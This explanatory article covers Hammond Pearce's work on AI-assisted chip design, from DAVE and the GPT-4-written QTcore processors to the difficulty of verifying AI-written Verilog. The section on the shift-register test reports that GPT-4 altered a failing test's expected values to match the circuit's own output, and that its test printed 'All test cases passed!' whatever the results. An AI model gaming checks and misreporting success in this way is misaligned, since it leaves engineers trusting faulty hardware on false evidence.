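# Hammond Pearce on AI-assisted chip design: wider access, checking and hardware security

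## Who Hammond Pearce is and how a chip gets designed

Hammond Pearce is a computer engineer at UNSW Sydney. He works on hardware security and on what happens when engineers give parts of their job to a large language model (LLM). An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code that writes text or code in reply to a prompt. In 2023 he designed two small processors in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4, and one of them was manufactured as a working chip. He has since argued that LLMs could let more people design chips, and has warned that LLMs' mistakes are hard to catch in hardware.

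Pearce earned a bachelor's degree in computer systems engineering from the University of Auckland in 2014 and a doctorate there in 2020. According to UNSW's *Dr Hammond Pearce*, he has also been a web developer, a contractor on battery electronics and, in 2019, an intern at NASA's Ames centre in California. He then spent three years at New York University (NYU), first as a postdoctoral associate and then as a research assistant professor. He left in 2023, according to NYU Tandon's *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand”*, and moved to UNSW, where he is now a Senior Lecturer.

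Much of his published work is about language models that write code, design hardware or look for bugs. Other papers cover attacks on 3D printers, industrial control systems and circuit boards. In UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026) he calls himself "a computer engineer, not a computer scientist" and says he started out by playing with the controllers his father brought home. He runs a course on hardware security and builds cheap circuit boards for students to break into and then defend.

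### From a page of English to a chip

A digital chip starts as a plain-English specification of what the circuit has to do, which signals go in and out, how fast it must run and how much room it may take up. For a processor, the specification also lists the instructions that programs can use. Hardware engineers then translate it into code in a hardware description language (HDL), which in Pearce's work is Verilog. In *Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023), a paper about the first processor designed with GPT-4, Pearce and three NYU colleagues call this translation time-consuming and error-prone. It is the step they most wanted to automate.

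Verilog looks like ordinary program code, which is part of the trouble with it. A program is mostly a list of things to do one after another. A Verilog file describes parts that all sit on the chip together and all work at once, many of them in step with a clock signal that flips between 0 and 1. Take a shift register, a row of one-bit memory cells in which every bit moves along one place per clock tick:

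```verilog
module shift4 (input clk, input rst, input d,
               output reg [3:0] q);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst) q <= 4'b0000;
    else     q <= {q[2:0], d};
endmodule
```

Here `q` is the row of four cells. Each time the clock rises from 0 to 1 (`posedge clk`), the circuit clears the row if the reset signal `rst` is on. Otherwise it drops the leftmost bit, moves the other three one place left and adds the new bit `d` on the right. If the input is a single 1 followed by 0s, the row becomes 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 and then 0000.

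Now suppose a programmer who knows C but no hardware writes the shift out one bit at a time:

```verilog
q[0] = d;
q[1] = q[0];
q[2] = q[1];
q[3] = q[2];
```

With `=`, each line takes effect before the next one, so the new bit runs through all four cells in a single tick. The row is then always 0000 or 1111. If each `=` is replaced with `<=`, every line uses the values from before the tick, which gives a shift register again. Both versions are legal Verilog and produce a circuit.

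The specialised skill is knowing which text stands for which circuit. Luu points out in *Verilog is weird* that most of what one could write in Verilog has no sensible hardware equivalent. The software that converts such code will pick the nearest thing it recognises or produce nothing, and it may not warn the designer. The shift register that GPT-4 wrote for Pearce's first processor had an adjustable width, but it failed at a width of one bit because the expression for "every bit but the top one" then pointed at a bit numbered −1. After it was told of the problem, GPT-4 rewrote the code with a separate case for that width.

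Verification means finding such errors before manufacture by checking that the design does what the specification requires. Engineers do much of this through simulation, in which software imitates the circuit tick by tick while separate code, called a testbench, feeds in inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A testbench can catch only the errors that show up in the cases its writer thought of. For example, one that fed the faulty register above a long run of 1s and checked the row only at the end would miss the error. Engineers can also load the design into an FPGA, a chip that they can reconfigure after manufacture, to test it on real hardware without fabricating a new chip.

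The next step is synthesis, which automatically translates the HDL code into a network of logic gates. Layout software then places each gate on the silicon, draws the wires between them and works out whether signals will arrive in time for the next clock tick. It produces a file of geometric shapes, which the designer sends off for manufacture in a step called tapeout. A run at a chip factory costs far too much for one tiny circuit, so small designs usually share a run, called a shuttle, and split the cost. Pearce's first GPT-4 processor went through a shuttle scheme called Tiny Tapeout, which limited it to eight input bits, eight output bits and 1,000 standard cells (ready-made blocks of about a gate each).

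After that the designer waits for the chip to be made. QTcore-C1, the second processor, won a design contest in June 2023 and was running as a chip that December. When the chip comes back, somebody has to mount it on a board, power it up, run programs on it and check whether it behaves as it did in simulation.

GPT-4 did less of this sequence than the headlines suggested. For the first processor, QTcore-A1, Blocklove and colleagues report that it produced most of the specification and all of the processor's Verilog. The human engineer steered the conversation, carried decisions from one chat to the next and checked the output. He also wrote the testbenches and the wrapper, the file that connects the processor to the rest of the shared chip. OpenLane, a conventional open-source package, did the synthesis and layout. In *QTCore-C1*, Pearce describes much the same split for the second chip,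 with GPT-4 writing the functional Verilog below the wrapper and Pearce writing the testbenches. The team's claim to the first "wholly-AI-written HDL for tapeout" therefore covers the description of the processor, but not the checking, the layout or the testing of the silicon.

It is a little harder to say how much the human brought to the work. *Chip-Chat* describes the human as an "experienced hardware design engineer". In *Exclusive Interview*, for the electronics site All About Circuits, Hertz (2023) quotes Pearce as saying "I'm not a chip design expert at all" and adding that he had never designed a chip before. These descriptions can both be true, because Pearce had done years of hardware research and had worked with AI-written Verilog since 2020, but had never had a chip of his own manufactured.

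### DAVE, the first attempt

That earlier work began with GPT-2, an early and much weaker language model from OpenAI. In *DAVE* (short for "Deriving Automatically Verilog from English"), Pearce, Tan and Karri (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning they trained it further on examples of the one job they wanted done. *Veritas* (2025), a paper on generating Verilog, credits *DAVE* as the first project to fine-tune GPT-2 to generate Verilog.

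Fine-tuning needs examples, in this case English descriptions paired with the correct Verilog. The team made theirs from templates, which were sentence patterns with slots for signal names and numbers, each tied to a matching pattern of code. The tasks were typical of an introductory digital-design textbook, such as the logic for an alarm light, a register, or a circuit that steps through a fixed sequence of outputs. Some prompts stated the logic directly (take the NOR of `a` and `b` and put it in `c`). Others described a situation from which the model had to infer the logic. In one, a vault has three sensors that read 0 when someone presses a switch, and the lock should open when all three switches are pressed, so the lock signal must be 1 only when every sensor reads 0.

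DAVE got 94.8% of the test tasks right, which is the figure given as "almost 95%" in later accounts. That was a meaningful result for a 2020 model, but we can learn very little from it about designing chips.

The test prompts came largely from the same templates as the training examples, so a high score mostly shows that the model had learnt the templates. One of the harder prompts in *DAVE* is for a register, the vault lock and a second register, which are three small, unrelated circuits, whereas the parts of a real design have to work together. The designer also had to name every signal in the prompt, and so do much of the design before the model started. GPT-2 could handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 4,000 characters for the prompt and the answer together. GPT-4's side of the conversation for QTcore-A1, a very small processor, came to about 207,000 characters.

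Blocklove and colleagues describe the DAVE evaluation as lexical, meaning that it compares the text of the answers. This method can fail a correct circuit that is written differently from the expected answer. It also works only where each question has one expected answer, which an engineer's specification doesn't provide.

An outsider, Bild, showed how narrow the model's skill was within minutes of trying the team's public demonstration. Bild described the test in *Dave, I Really Think I'm Entitled to an Answer to That Question*, written for the site Hackster. For a supplied example that tested whether `a` and `b` were both true, the model correctly returned `a & b`. When Bild changed "Given" to "For" and "true" to "1", it returned `1 & b`, which ignores `a`. When asked to set a variable to 7, it returned a formula containing two signals that weren't in the request.

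Pearce and his co-authors have acknowledged DAVE's limits. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* (Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that Pearce co-wrote, describes DAVE as a small model for "a limited set of functions". *Chip-Chat* says the model "does not generalize to unfamiliar tasks" because its training data was limited.

In 2026, Pearce told UNSW that DAVE was the first of his projects any technology magazine had written about, and that he was delighted "even though they savaged it". He did not name the magazine, but he may have meant Hackaday, which published *I'm Sorry Dave, You Shouldn't Write Verilog* in 2020. "Savaged" is a bit strong, though, since Hackaday also thanked the team for the effort. Hackaday questioned whether DAVE was "more than a parlor trick" and argued that English is a poor medium for circuits because the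 user must still define the problem exactly, then find the phrasing that makes the model produce the right code. Verilog exists because it is compact and leaves little room for misreading.

That objection was right about DAVE but is weaker against a model that can hold a conversation. One reader commented under the Hackaday article that what was missing was feedback, because customers can rarely say what they want and an engineer works it out over several rounds of questions and revisions. GPT-2 with a template could not do that, but by 2023 GPT-4 could do some of it, and Pearce could start a design session by stating his constraints and asking how to begin.

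### Where his views are on record

Pearce has explained himself in public in a handful of places:

- Interviews in 2023, among them the one with Hertz, published on 16 June.
- Written answers for Efabless, the chip-making platform that ran the contest QTcore-C1 won. He says there that he wanted to build the design "without writing a single line of Verilog".
- A post on his own blog in December 2023, about the finished chip.
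- A talk at NYU on 28 February 2024. The abstract, in NYU Tandon's *Chip-Chat* (2024), sets a shortage of trained engineers beside a shortage of hardware code for models to learn from.
- The UNSW profile of 10 February 2026.

Pearce wrote the contest answers and the blog post himself. A journalist wrote up the interview and a university's communications staff wrote the profile, and both chose what to quote from him.

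Some of the best-known lines about the project come from Siddharth Garg, a co-author at NYU, rather than Pearce. In the NYU Tandon release on the finished chip, Garg described a biologist with no training in chip design who can "bring to life their new idea in silicon" and hoped for a "more democratic chip design environment". In NYU Tandon's *Chips for the Rest of Us*, he said "You could literally speak out what you wanted your chip to do". The promise to "blow open access to successful chip design" appears in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT designed a processor and it has been successfully fabricated* with no speaker named.

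In a later NYU release about using AI to plant hidden flaws in chips, Jason Blocklove, the study's lead author, warns that nobody can fix a manufactured chip without replacing it. The release lists Pearce only as a co-author, though it appears on NYU Tandon's page titled *Hammond Pearce*.

Pearce's only quotation in the release on the finished chip comes from his blog, where he wrote that LLMs have "enormous potential to simplify, democratize, and accelerate hardware development". He shares Garg's hope, but the example of the biologist comes from Garg.

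## The claim that conversation with AI opens chip design to more people

Pearce set out most of his case in the June 2023 interview with Hertz. It runs roughly like this:

1. Few people can write an HDL, and it is hard to become an expert in one.
2. Because those people are scarce, the best engineers spend time on what he calls "menial things".
3. An LLM can do the easy parts quickly.
4. Engineers can then concentrate on the harder parts.
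5. People who never learnt an HDL can start designing chips, because they can describe what they want in English.

Pearce gave the first four steps, which are about productivity, in his own words. Hertz attributes the fifth, which is about access, to the team as a whole. The line from Pearce's blog, "simplify, democratize, and accelerate", combines productivity and access, but claims about each need separate evidence. A tool can double an expert's output and still be of little use to a beginner if using it well depends on noticing when its answers are wrong.

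Pearce did not expect engineers to lose their jobs. "It's not about replacing the engineers," he told Hertz, because there would always be tasks the models couldn't do and weaknesses in their output.

Garg's claim about the biologist is much stronger than the fifth step, which would be true if, say, a programmer who had once taken a course in digital logic could now get a chip made. Garg's biologist has "no prior expertise in chip design", in the words NYU Tandon quotes, and so would not know what a register or a clock signal is.

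### QTcore-A1

Pearce began QTcore-A1 by telling GPT-4 that they were "severely constrained on space and I/O" and had to fit the design into 1,000 standard cells. He thought this would restrict them to "an accumulator-based 8-bit architecture with no multi-byte instructions", and asked how they should start.

Before GPT-4 had written anything, Pearce had already seen, as that message shows, that a tiny chip needed short instructions and that short instructions pointed to an accumulator-based processor. In such a processor, one register, the accumulator, takes part in nearly every calculation. An "add" instruction therefore has to name only one other value, and the result goes back into the accumulator. If an 8-bit instruction uses three bits to specify the operation, five are left for a memory address, enough for 32 locations. An instruction that named two such addresses would need thirteen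 bits and would not fit in a byte.

He later described the exchange to Hertz more loosely: "I just asked, 'I want a processor. What should I do?'" A biologist could send that message, but writing the one Pearce actually sent takes some knowledge of how processors work.

GPT-4 contributed to the design as well as the code. It and Pearce worked out the instruction set together, which lists the operations the processor can perform and the bit pattern for each. Pearce then used a separate conversation for each part of the processor, because GPT-4 could process only a limited amount of text at once. To fit the design into a thousand cells, he had to cut the memory to 17 bytes, for program and data together. Each bit held in a register takes up at least one cell, so those 136 bits used more than an eighth of the thousand available. Hertz compares the result to a PIC, a common family of cheap microcontrollers,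 which seems generous for a machine with room for so short a program.

The whole job took 125 messages from Pearce. Blocklove and colleagues also count 65 answers that he had GPT-4 regenerate, or about one for every two messages. The message count is impressive and is the figure that got quoted, but the regenerations matter more for newcomers because somebody had to judge that those answers weren't good enough.

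### QTcore-C1 and the Efabless contest

The second processor came out of a contest for AI-generated open-source chips, with a deadline only a few weeks after the announcement. Efabless supplied each design with a ready-made surround called Caravel, which contained a small processor and the connections to the outside world. Pearce wanted to build a helper for that processor, with a timer, some input and output lines and a way to interrupt the main processor when the helper needed attention.

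Pearce said in his answers for Efabless that he avoided MIPS and RISC-V, two standard instruction sets, because many people have published processors for them online and GPT-4 might have reproduced one. With a new instruction set, he argued, the model had to show "capability for generalization and creativity".

This sensible precaution rules out the crudest kind of copying, but not borrowing at a smaller scale. Accumulator machines are a textbook design, and so are the registers and multiplexers (circuits that select one of several signals) inside them. GPT-4's training data presumably included thousands of examples of these parts, but it did not include this instruction set or a control unit that decoded it.

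Pearce again settled the instruction set in one conversation and had GPT-4 write the components in others. GPT-4 also wrote an assembler, a program that turns readable instructions into the bits the processor runs, so that he could load test programs into the simulated design. The test programs exposed several bugs. Sometimes GPT-4 found the cause when Pearce told it only that something was going wrong. At other times he had to be very specific, telling it to "change the variable type, change this constant". In those cases GPT-4 saved him the typing, but he still had to read the Verilog and find the fault himself.

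Efabless manufactured the winning design as part of the prize. The chips that arrived in December had faults, but Pearce filmed one running a Christmas light display. Tom's Hardware pointed out at the time that GPT-4 had not designed a whole CPU and that "co-processor" was more accurate.

### Was Pearce a newcomer?

Pearce told Hertz that his lack of expertise was one of the reasons the result was so impressive. But he was unusually well prepared for a beginner. He says on his blog that he had long taught the design of small processors, and he asked GPT-4 to help him build one.

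The two QTcore chips are therefore good evidence that someone who understands processors can get one made without writing its Verilog. This does widen access, since many programmers and electronics students know roughly how a processor works but have never learnt an HDL well. The chips are hardly evidence that Garg's biologist could get a chip made. The Chip-Chat team did not run the obvious experiment of giving GPT-4 to several biologists and counting the working chips.

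NYU's teaching suggests that its engineers don't expect conversation alone to be enough. *Chips for the Rest of Us* describes Chips4All, an NYU Tandon programme for graduate students in science and technology. Each team pairs a hardware designer with an expert in another field, and the two take each other's courses before building a prototype for a task such as genome sequencing. Another course, for professionals without a technical background, lasts 28 weeks and ends with a design sent to Tiny Tapeout. Both are plausible ways for a biologist to turn an idea into a chip, either by working with an engineer or by learning some engineering.

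### What the June 2023 coverage got wrong

Press coverage in June 2023 could easily have led readers to believe that the claim had already been proven. Hertz opened the article by saying that the NYU researchers had used ChatGPT to "design and physically manufacture a microprocessor". Tom's Hardware went further in *Conversation With ChatGPT Was Enough to Develop Part of a CPU*: "It was manufactured; it was benchmarked, and it worked."

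None of this had happened. The chip was QTcore-A1, which Pearce had submitted to Tiny Tapeout's third run. According to Tiny Tapeout's published list of runs, that run closed on 23 April 2023 and the chips shipped on 28 March 2024, more than nine months after the articles. (QTcore-C1 was designed second but arrived first.) The team had benchmarked the language models on eight small circuits, which may be where Tom's Hardware got the word.

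Pearce's own statement was accurate. The same Tom's Hardware article quotes him calling the work the first fully AI-generated HDL "sent for fabrication into a physical chip". Both articles seem to have turned "sent for fabrication" into "fabricated". That error matters more in chip design than it would in most fields, because fabrication takes months and many designs fail along the way.

The Tom's Hardware article also calls the wish to remove the need for HDL fluency "a bit more concerning", because the skill is rare and designers who lost it would depend on software they can't inspect and on a connection to someone else's server. This worry has held up better than the article's facts. Pearce's remark about engineers doing menial work is printed next to it, but he was not replying to it. The same words appear in Hertz's interview.

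Still, Pearce's position contains an answer for today's experts. If the models will always have weaknesses, companies will always need engineers who can read HDL, and an LLM will only do the dull part of their work. This is less convincing for the next generation, because people usually become good at something hard by first doing a lot of the easy version, and Pearce wants to give that easy work to the LLM.

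### Getting the chip made

People who know how to design a chip still need someone to manufacture it. For the two QTcore chips, cheap shuttle runs mattered at least as much as GPT-4.

A place on QTcore-A1's manufacturing run cost $100 plus shipping, including a development board, according to *Matthew Venn Launches Tiny Tapeout 3*. The price was low because many designs shared each chip. An ordinary shuttle divides a silicon wafer among several chips, and Tiny Tapeout then divides one of those chips among a hundred or more designs. Each customer gets a chip containing everyone's circuits and selects their own. Sharing the chip also limited Pearce to 1,000 cells.

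A project with a chip to itself cost far more. Tom's Hardware reported that Efabless charged from $9,750 at the end of 2023, a fee Pearce avoided by winning the contest. People in the field still considered this cheap. In KenoFischer's *Efabless*, a Hacker News thread from March 2025, one engineer recalled that "you just needed your verilog and a credit card". He wrote that other low-cost services require expensive proprietary software and a conversation with a sales team before a customer can learn the price.

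That thread was about Efabless, which had just closed. *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble* recounts that the company cited "funding challenges", less than a month after one of its executives promised it "a bright future". A user called kiwih, apparently Pearce, since he mentions taping out the first chip written by ChatGPT, said he was "devastated" and called the closure a real loss for universities and hobbyists.

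The closure also stranded other people's chips. One Tiny Tapeout run was waiting for packaging and another was still at the factory, and nobody knew whether either would arrive, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down*. Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear* reported 135 designs in the first run and nearly 370 in the second. Tiny Tapeout had most of them made again at IHP, a German chip institute, but those chips were on loan and could go only to customers in the EU and Switzerland, according to an FAQ from Tiny Tapeout (2025). The first stranded run shipped in December 2025, and the second still has no shipping date.

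The supply has since recovered. Two people from Efabless started a successor, ChipFoundry, which bought the old company's patents and technology in September 2025 (ChipFoundry, 2025). Tiny Tapeout noted that ChipFoundry at first ran a shuttle only if customers filled at least half the places, which suggests thin margins. Another newcomer, wafer.space, launched at $7,000 for 1,000 finished chips, about ten times as many as in a run at SkyWater, the American factory that made both QTcore chips, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space*. For one run in 2025, Tiny Tapeout charged €50 for the space for a single small circuit, €100 for a development kit and €25 for shipping.

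Customers have also come back. Tiny Tapeout's public runs that closed in 2023 held 417 designs, and those that closed in 2026 held 1,892. Two runs that closed on 30 November 2026 held 497 between them. Tiny Tapeout expects to ship the chips from those two runs in late June 2027, which is still a long wait, and language models can do little to shorten it.

These totals don't separate designs written with AI help from the rest, so they don't show that LLMs caused the growth, and there are other good explanations. Tiny Tapeout's *2025 Year in Review* counts eight workshops for 500 people that year. At one event in Latvia in 2026, 90 participants submitted 75 designs, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Chipathon 2026 at Riga Technical University*. Beginners also don't have to write Verilog to take part. Tiny Tapeout's guide starts them on Wokwi, a tool for connecting logic gates on a screen, so HDL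 had stopped being the barrier to a very small first chip even without LLMs.

Many newcomers could use an FPGA instead of having a chip manufactured. One participant in the Hacker News thread asked why anyone would manufacture a digital circuit in SkyWater's old 130-nanometre process when they could load it into an FPGA. Others gave reasons, including analogue features and a lower cost per chip in large numbers. But for a biologist who wants to find out whether a custom circuit would speed up an analysis, an FPGA board is the obvious place to start because it avoids the wait for manufacturing.

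### Who designs chips with AI in 2026

In his contest answers, Pearce said he would like to try a larger design next, perhaps an accelerator, which is a chip specialised for one kind of calculation. He thought it would be particularly interesting if GPT-4 could design hardware for running GPT-type models. Three years later, OpenAI had a chip for running such models.

OpenAI (2026) announced the chip, called Jalapeño, on 24 June. It runs trained language models, and the first samples were working in the lab by then. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took it from initial design to tapeout in nine months, which OpenAI believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. The company credits close work between its software and hardware teams, Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and its own models, which sped up "parts of the design and optimization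 process". OpenAI does not say which parts or by how much, and Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says the extent of AI's role is unclear.

The people using the models already had experience in chip design. Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, had previously led Google's work on its own AI chips and had a team of about 40 by September 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI signs $10B chip deal with Broadcom* (2025). OpenAI uses Pearce's word, "democratize", in a different sense. It hopes faster chip design will make computing cheaper, so that more people can use AI.

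The shortage of engineers in Pearce's first step continues. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article by a Chinese investment newsletter, reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies have trouble hiring engineers who know advanced chip-design software. That is a broader skill than writing HDL, so the figure supports his point only loosely. The article also describes three groups of start-ups. Some sell AI agents that plug into the tools chip companies already use, others build training exercises for the AI labs, and a third group wants to supply custom chips to companies that have never had their own. The newsletter prefers the first two as investments, partly because most real designs are kept private by established chip companies, which may see the third group as competitors.

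Architect Labs belongs to that third group and comes closest to Pearce's fifth step. It raised $24 million in June 2026 to let any company have custom chips (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). In August it presented Redwood, an accelerator that its AI system designed and verified in under two weeks. The system wrote the hardware description, the tests and the software to run on it. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Redwood is running AI models on an FPGA and has not yet been manufactured as its own chip.

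Redwood goes well beyond the QTcore chips, for which Pearce had to write the testbenches himself. It also weakens, at least for HDL, his prediction that there would always be jobs the models can't do. The only job left to humans was writing the specification, which Architect Labs gave to two chip architects. Pearce did a small version of that job in his first message to GPT-4, when he asked for an accumulator and one-byte instructions.

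## Why AI-written hardware is hard to check

Pearce wrote the testbenches for QTcore-A1 himself because GPT-4 had been much worse at testing circuits than at designing them. He and his NYU colleagues learnt this in the spring of 2023 from a benchmark of eight small circuits, the other experiment in *Chip-Chat*.

### The 2023 benchmark

The circuits were the kind undergraduates build, including a shift register, a traffic-light controller and a roller for dice with 4, 6, 8 or 20 sides. For each one, the team gave a chatbot a short specification and asked for the Verilog. In the same conversation, they then asked for a testbench to check the design.

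The team first tried four chatbots on the shift register. Google's Bard made the one-bit data input eight bits wide, and the Verilog from HuggingChat, an open-source chatbot, soon turned into gibberish. Neither chatbot got the design right in five more attempts. The team therefore ran the full benchmark only on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, three times per circuit, for a total of 48 conversations.

The engineer helped the model in fixed steps. If the code failed to compile or the simulation reported an error, he pasted the message back and asked for fixes. When the same kind of error had appeared three times, he named the type of mistake. If that didn't work, he gave a more specific hint, and finally he pointed to the exact place and explained the repair. A run failed if the error remained after all these steps, if the engineer had to write any Verilog, or if the conversation went past 25 messages,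 OpenAI's three-hour limit for GPT-4 users at the time.

| Most help needed before the design passed its test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Error messages only | 9 | 2 |
| Simple human hint | 8 | 4 |
| Moderate human hint | 0 | 2 |
| Advanced human hint | 4 | 0 |
| Never passed | 2 | 14 |
| **Passed and met the specification** | **20** | **3** |

In the team's own results, 12 of GPT-4's 22 passes needed human help, which contradicts its statement that most needed only error messages.

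The last row exists because a pass meant only that a design satisfied a test written by the same model, so the engineers read every passing design. Seven of GPT-3.5's ten passing designs were wrong, including both that had passed without any help.

GPT-4's designs mostly needed little or no change, but its tests needed repairs. It did worst with circuits that step through a series of states, such as the traffic light. For these, it could not work out what the output should be at each step unless the engineer explained it at length.

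### A test that copied its answer

GPT-4's first shift register, which had eight cells, was correct, but the test GPT-4 wrote for it was wrong. The test fed in a 1 for eight ticks and then checked for 10000000. The right value was 11111111, since eight 1s fill the register. The simulator reported a third value, 01111111.

The fault was in the test, which read the register at the instant of the eighth tick. A register takes its new value just after the tick, so only seven of the 1s had arrived. A competent engineer would have corrected the expected value to 11111111 and read the register a moment later.

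When the engineer pasted in the error messages, GPT-4 changed the expected value to 01111111. It did the same in two other cases, replacing 10101010 with the 01010101 that the simulator had printed. The test then passed, but it no longer checked the design independently, because GPT-4 had copied the expected values from the output of the circuit under test. If the register had ignored its input and stayed at zero, the simulator would have reported 00000000, and the same repair would have made that the expected value. The team knew the design was sound because a person had read it.

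The test also printed "All test cases passed!" at the end regardless of the results. In the failing run, that line appeared directly below three error messages.

Two of GPT-4's three dice rollers passed their tests despite being wrong, and none of its other designs did. One rolled a 2 and then only 1s, whichever die the user chose. The other soon began repeating a small set of numbers. A test that only checks whether each roll is between 1 and the number of sides will accept both. Catching these faults requires making many rolls and checking how the results are distributed.

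The team had the first of its three sets of GPT-4 circuits manufactured. In *Evaluating LLMs for Hardware Design and Test*, Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2024) report that every circuit on the finished chip behaved as it had in simulation. But a chip that matches its simulation also reproduces the design's mistakes, and the results for that set include the dice roller that gets stuck on 1 and two circuits that never passed their tests.

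The 2024 paper uses the same conversations, held between 6 April and 12 May 2023, so it doesn't show how later models perform. It adds the warning that three runs per circuit are too few for statistical significance.

### What only the finished chip showed

In December 2023, Pearce described on his blog faults in QTcore-C1 that human-written tests had missed. One test had "passed" only because the simulator could inspect values inside the processor, while someone using the physical chip sees only what reaches its pins. The processor also failed to restart after a HALT instruction. A testbench that begins every program from a fresh start would miss this fault, which may be how it escaped.

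Since Pearce wrote the testbenches for this chip, the misleading test was presumably his mistake rather than GPT-4's. He seems to have been thinking of such mistakes when he told UNSW in February 2026 that LLMs often make mistakes and "if you don't know what you're doing, even me, I'll get trapped". He added that he had made mistakes in designs, had the physical object built and found that it didn't work.

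Pearce gives two reasons why hardware is harder for LLMs than software. The first is a lack of examples. According to the abstract of his February 2024 talk, published by NYU Tandon, the large volume of good, annotated code that models learn from "simply does not exist for hardware". This claim is a little too strong, since Pearce had avoided standard instruction sets because so many processors for them were online. It is more convincing for tests. *Chip-Chat* had already attributed GPT-4's poor testbenches to a shortage of open-source ones.

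His other reason is that hardware lacks the "instant feedback loops" of software. A simulator responds in seconds, but its results are only as reliable as the testbench. A conclusive test requires the manufactured chip, and Pearce waited about six months for QTcore-C1.

### The trouble for beginners

This complicates the claim that AI opens chip design to more people. The people who gain most from having GPT-4 write Verilog are the ones who can't write it themselves, and they are also the least likely to notice that 01111111 is the wrong answer.

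In the processor conversations, 57 of the 65 answers that Pearce regenerated came in the first eight of 19 topics. *Chip-Chat* attributes the drop to his growing experience with GPT-4. If that is right, part of the skill lies in handling the model, which beginners can learn in days, though some of the early topics may have been harder.

Later projects have tested these tools with real beginners. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026), 18 high-school students without experience worked in eight groups with an AI assistant built around Tiny Tapeout. All eight groups produced a working design in a 90-minute session. This is much better evidence for wider access than anything from 2023. However, the students' designs were easy to check, because the circuits drew pictures on a monitor and anyone can see whether a picture is wrong. Designers can't check a circuit that encrypts data or analyses a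 genome this way.

*From Prompts to Silicon* (2026), on a chip-design league for students, is more cautious. It finds that LLMs are a practical way into the field when engineering tools check their output, but warns that "access alone does not guarantee completion". The league also gave students mentors and structured project phases.

### AI-written Verilog in 2026

Models now do very well on circuits like those in the 2023 benchmark. *Kolpona* (2026) describes an AI agent (a model that runs tools and revises its own work) built on an open model of modest size. The agent solved 94.9% of the problems in VerilogEval and 92.0% of those in RTLLM, two standard collections of Verilog exercises. On CVDP, a harder set, it solved 46 of 78 problems (59.0%).

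AI agents still score low on harder tests. In October 2026, Nvidia and ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI for chip design, released a benchmark on which the best agent scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. That agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. ChipAgents made the benchmark difficult on purpose, so the score is a poor guide to how often agents fail at ordinary work.

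Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that their company's agent turned a 219-word requirements document into the finished layout of a whole processor in 12 hours, and also wrote the testbench. They estimate that the processor would be about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

The agent had an advantage that Pearce had denied GPT-4, because its processor used the standard RISC-V instruction set and the agent could compare its design with Spike, an existing program that simulates a RISC-V processor. The follow-up paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), acknowledges both this advantage and the possibility that the models' training data included published RISC-V designs. It also describes how a newer version of the agent spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for a recent data-compression algorithm, a task with far less existing work to copy from.

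### AI-written tests in 2026

The shift-register mistake still occurs. *VHDLSuite* (2026), which deals with another HDL, warns that when one LLM writes both a design and its test, the test may read signals on the wrong clock edge or expect values that the model worked out wrongly. GPT-4 made both mistakes in 2023. In one example, a correct design kept failing because the test expected the wrong bits to be 1. On the third round of repairs, the model corrected the test and left the design alone, rightly in this case. With fewer rounds, the project would have discarded a correct design.

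A popular shortcut is to have several models write the same circuit and trust the result if their versions behave alike. *NoTB* (2026) shows that when four designs agreed, they were correct between 43% and 84% of the time, depending only on which LLM had written the testbench used to compare them. A weak testbench makes different circuits look the same because it omits the inputs on which they differ.

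Researchers have tried several ways to make the test more independent. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) has the model write its tests from the specification without seeing the design. That would have prevented the copying of 01111111, but it doesn't help if the model misreads the specification the same way twice. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), a review, describes CorrectBench, which tries each test on a batch of imperfect designs. If most of them fail a test, the test is probably wrong. The review still lists full coverage and rare cases among the unsolved problems.

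Cryptographic circuits seem especially hard to test. In *AgentDV* (2026), an agent using Claude wrote test suites for nine existing designs, and on average 80.9% of its tests passed. All of the tests passed for a simple serial port, but only 55% did for two cryptographic circuits from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. When a test fails on an established design, the fault is usually in the test. Suites that pass can still miss faults, because on the public designs Claude's suites ran only 71.6% of the lines of code on average.

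An AI-written test can still beat a human-written one. The system in *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) tested a bridge between two on-chip buses and found that the bridge sometimes repeated a completed transfer. This happened only when single transfers arrived back to back while the receiving side was slow to respond. The AI-written testbench caught the bug, which the manual one had missed, because its test plan included that combination. This is only one bug, but GPT-4's testbenches in 2023 were far below this standard.

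### A bug that passed every standard test

*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of an AI working on real hardware. Over about six months, one developer and Claude built a circuit for encryption and digital signatures meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Claude wrote the Verilog, and the circuit ran on an FPGA.

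To sign a message, the circuit makes a candidate signature, checks that its numbers lie within set limits and tries again if any of them don't. The number of tries depends on the message. In Claude's version, the circuit decided whether to accept the candidate before the last one or two numbers had arrived from memory, so it never checked them. The shift-register test had gone wrong in much the same way, by reading a value too early. The missed check did no harm unless an unchecked number was the only one out of range. For one kind of message that happened on the fifth try, and the circuit issued an invalid signature.

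The design had passed the whole standard set of known-answer tests, which are fixed inputs with published outputs, and a run of about 84,000 checks with zero failures recorded in the log. A later run exposed the bug by using random inputs and comparing the circuit's output, byte for byte, with that of a reference program. After the fix, the circuit produced 301,343 signatures without an error.

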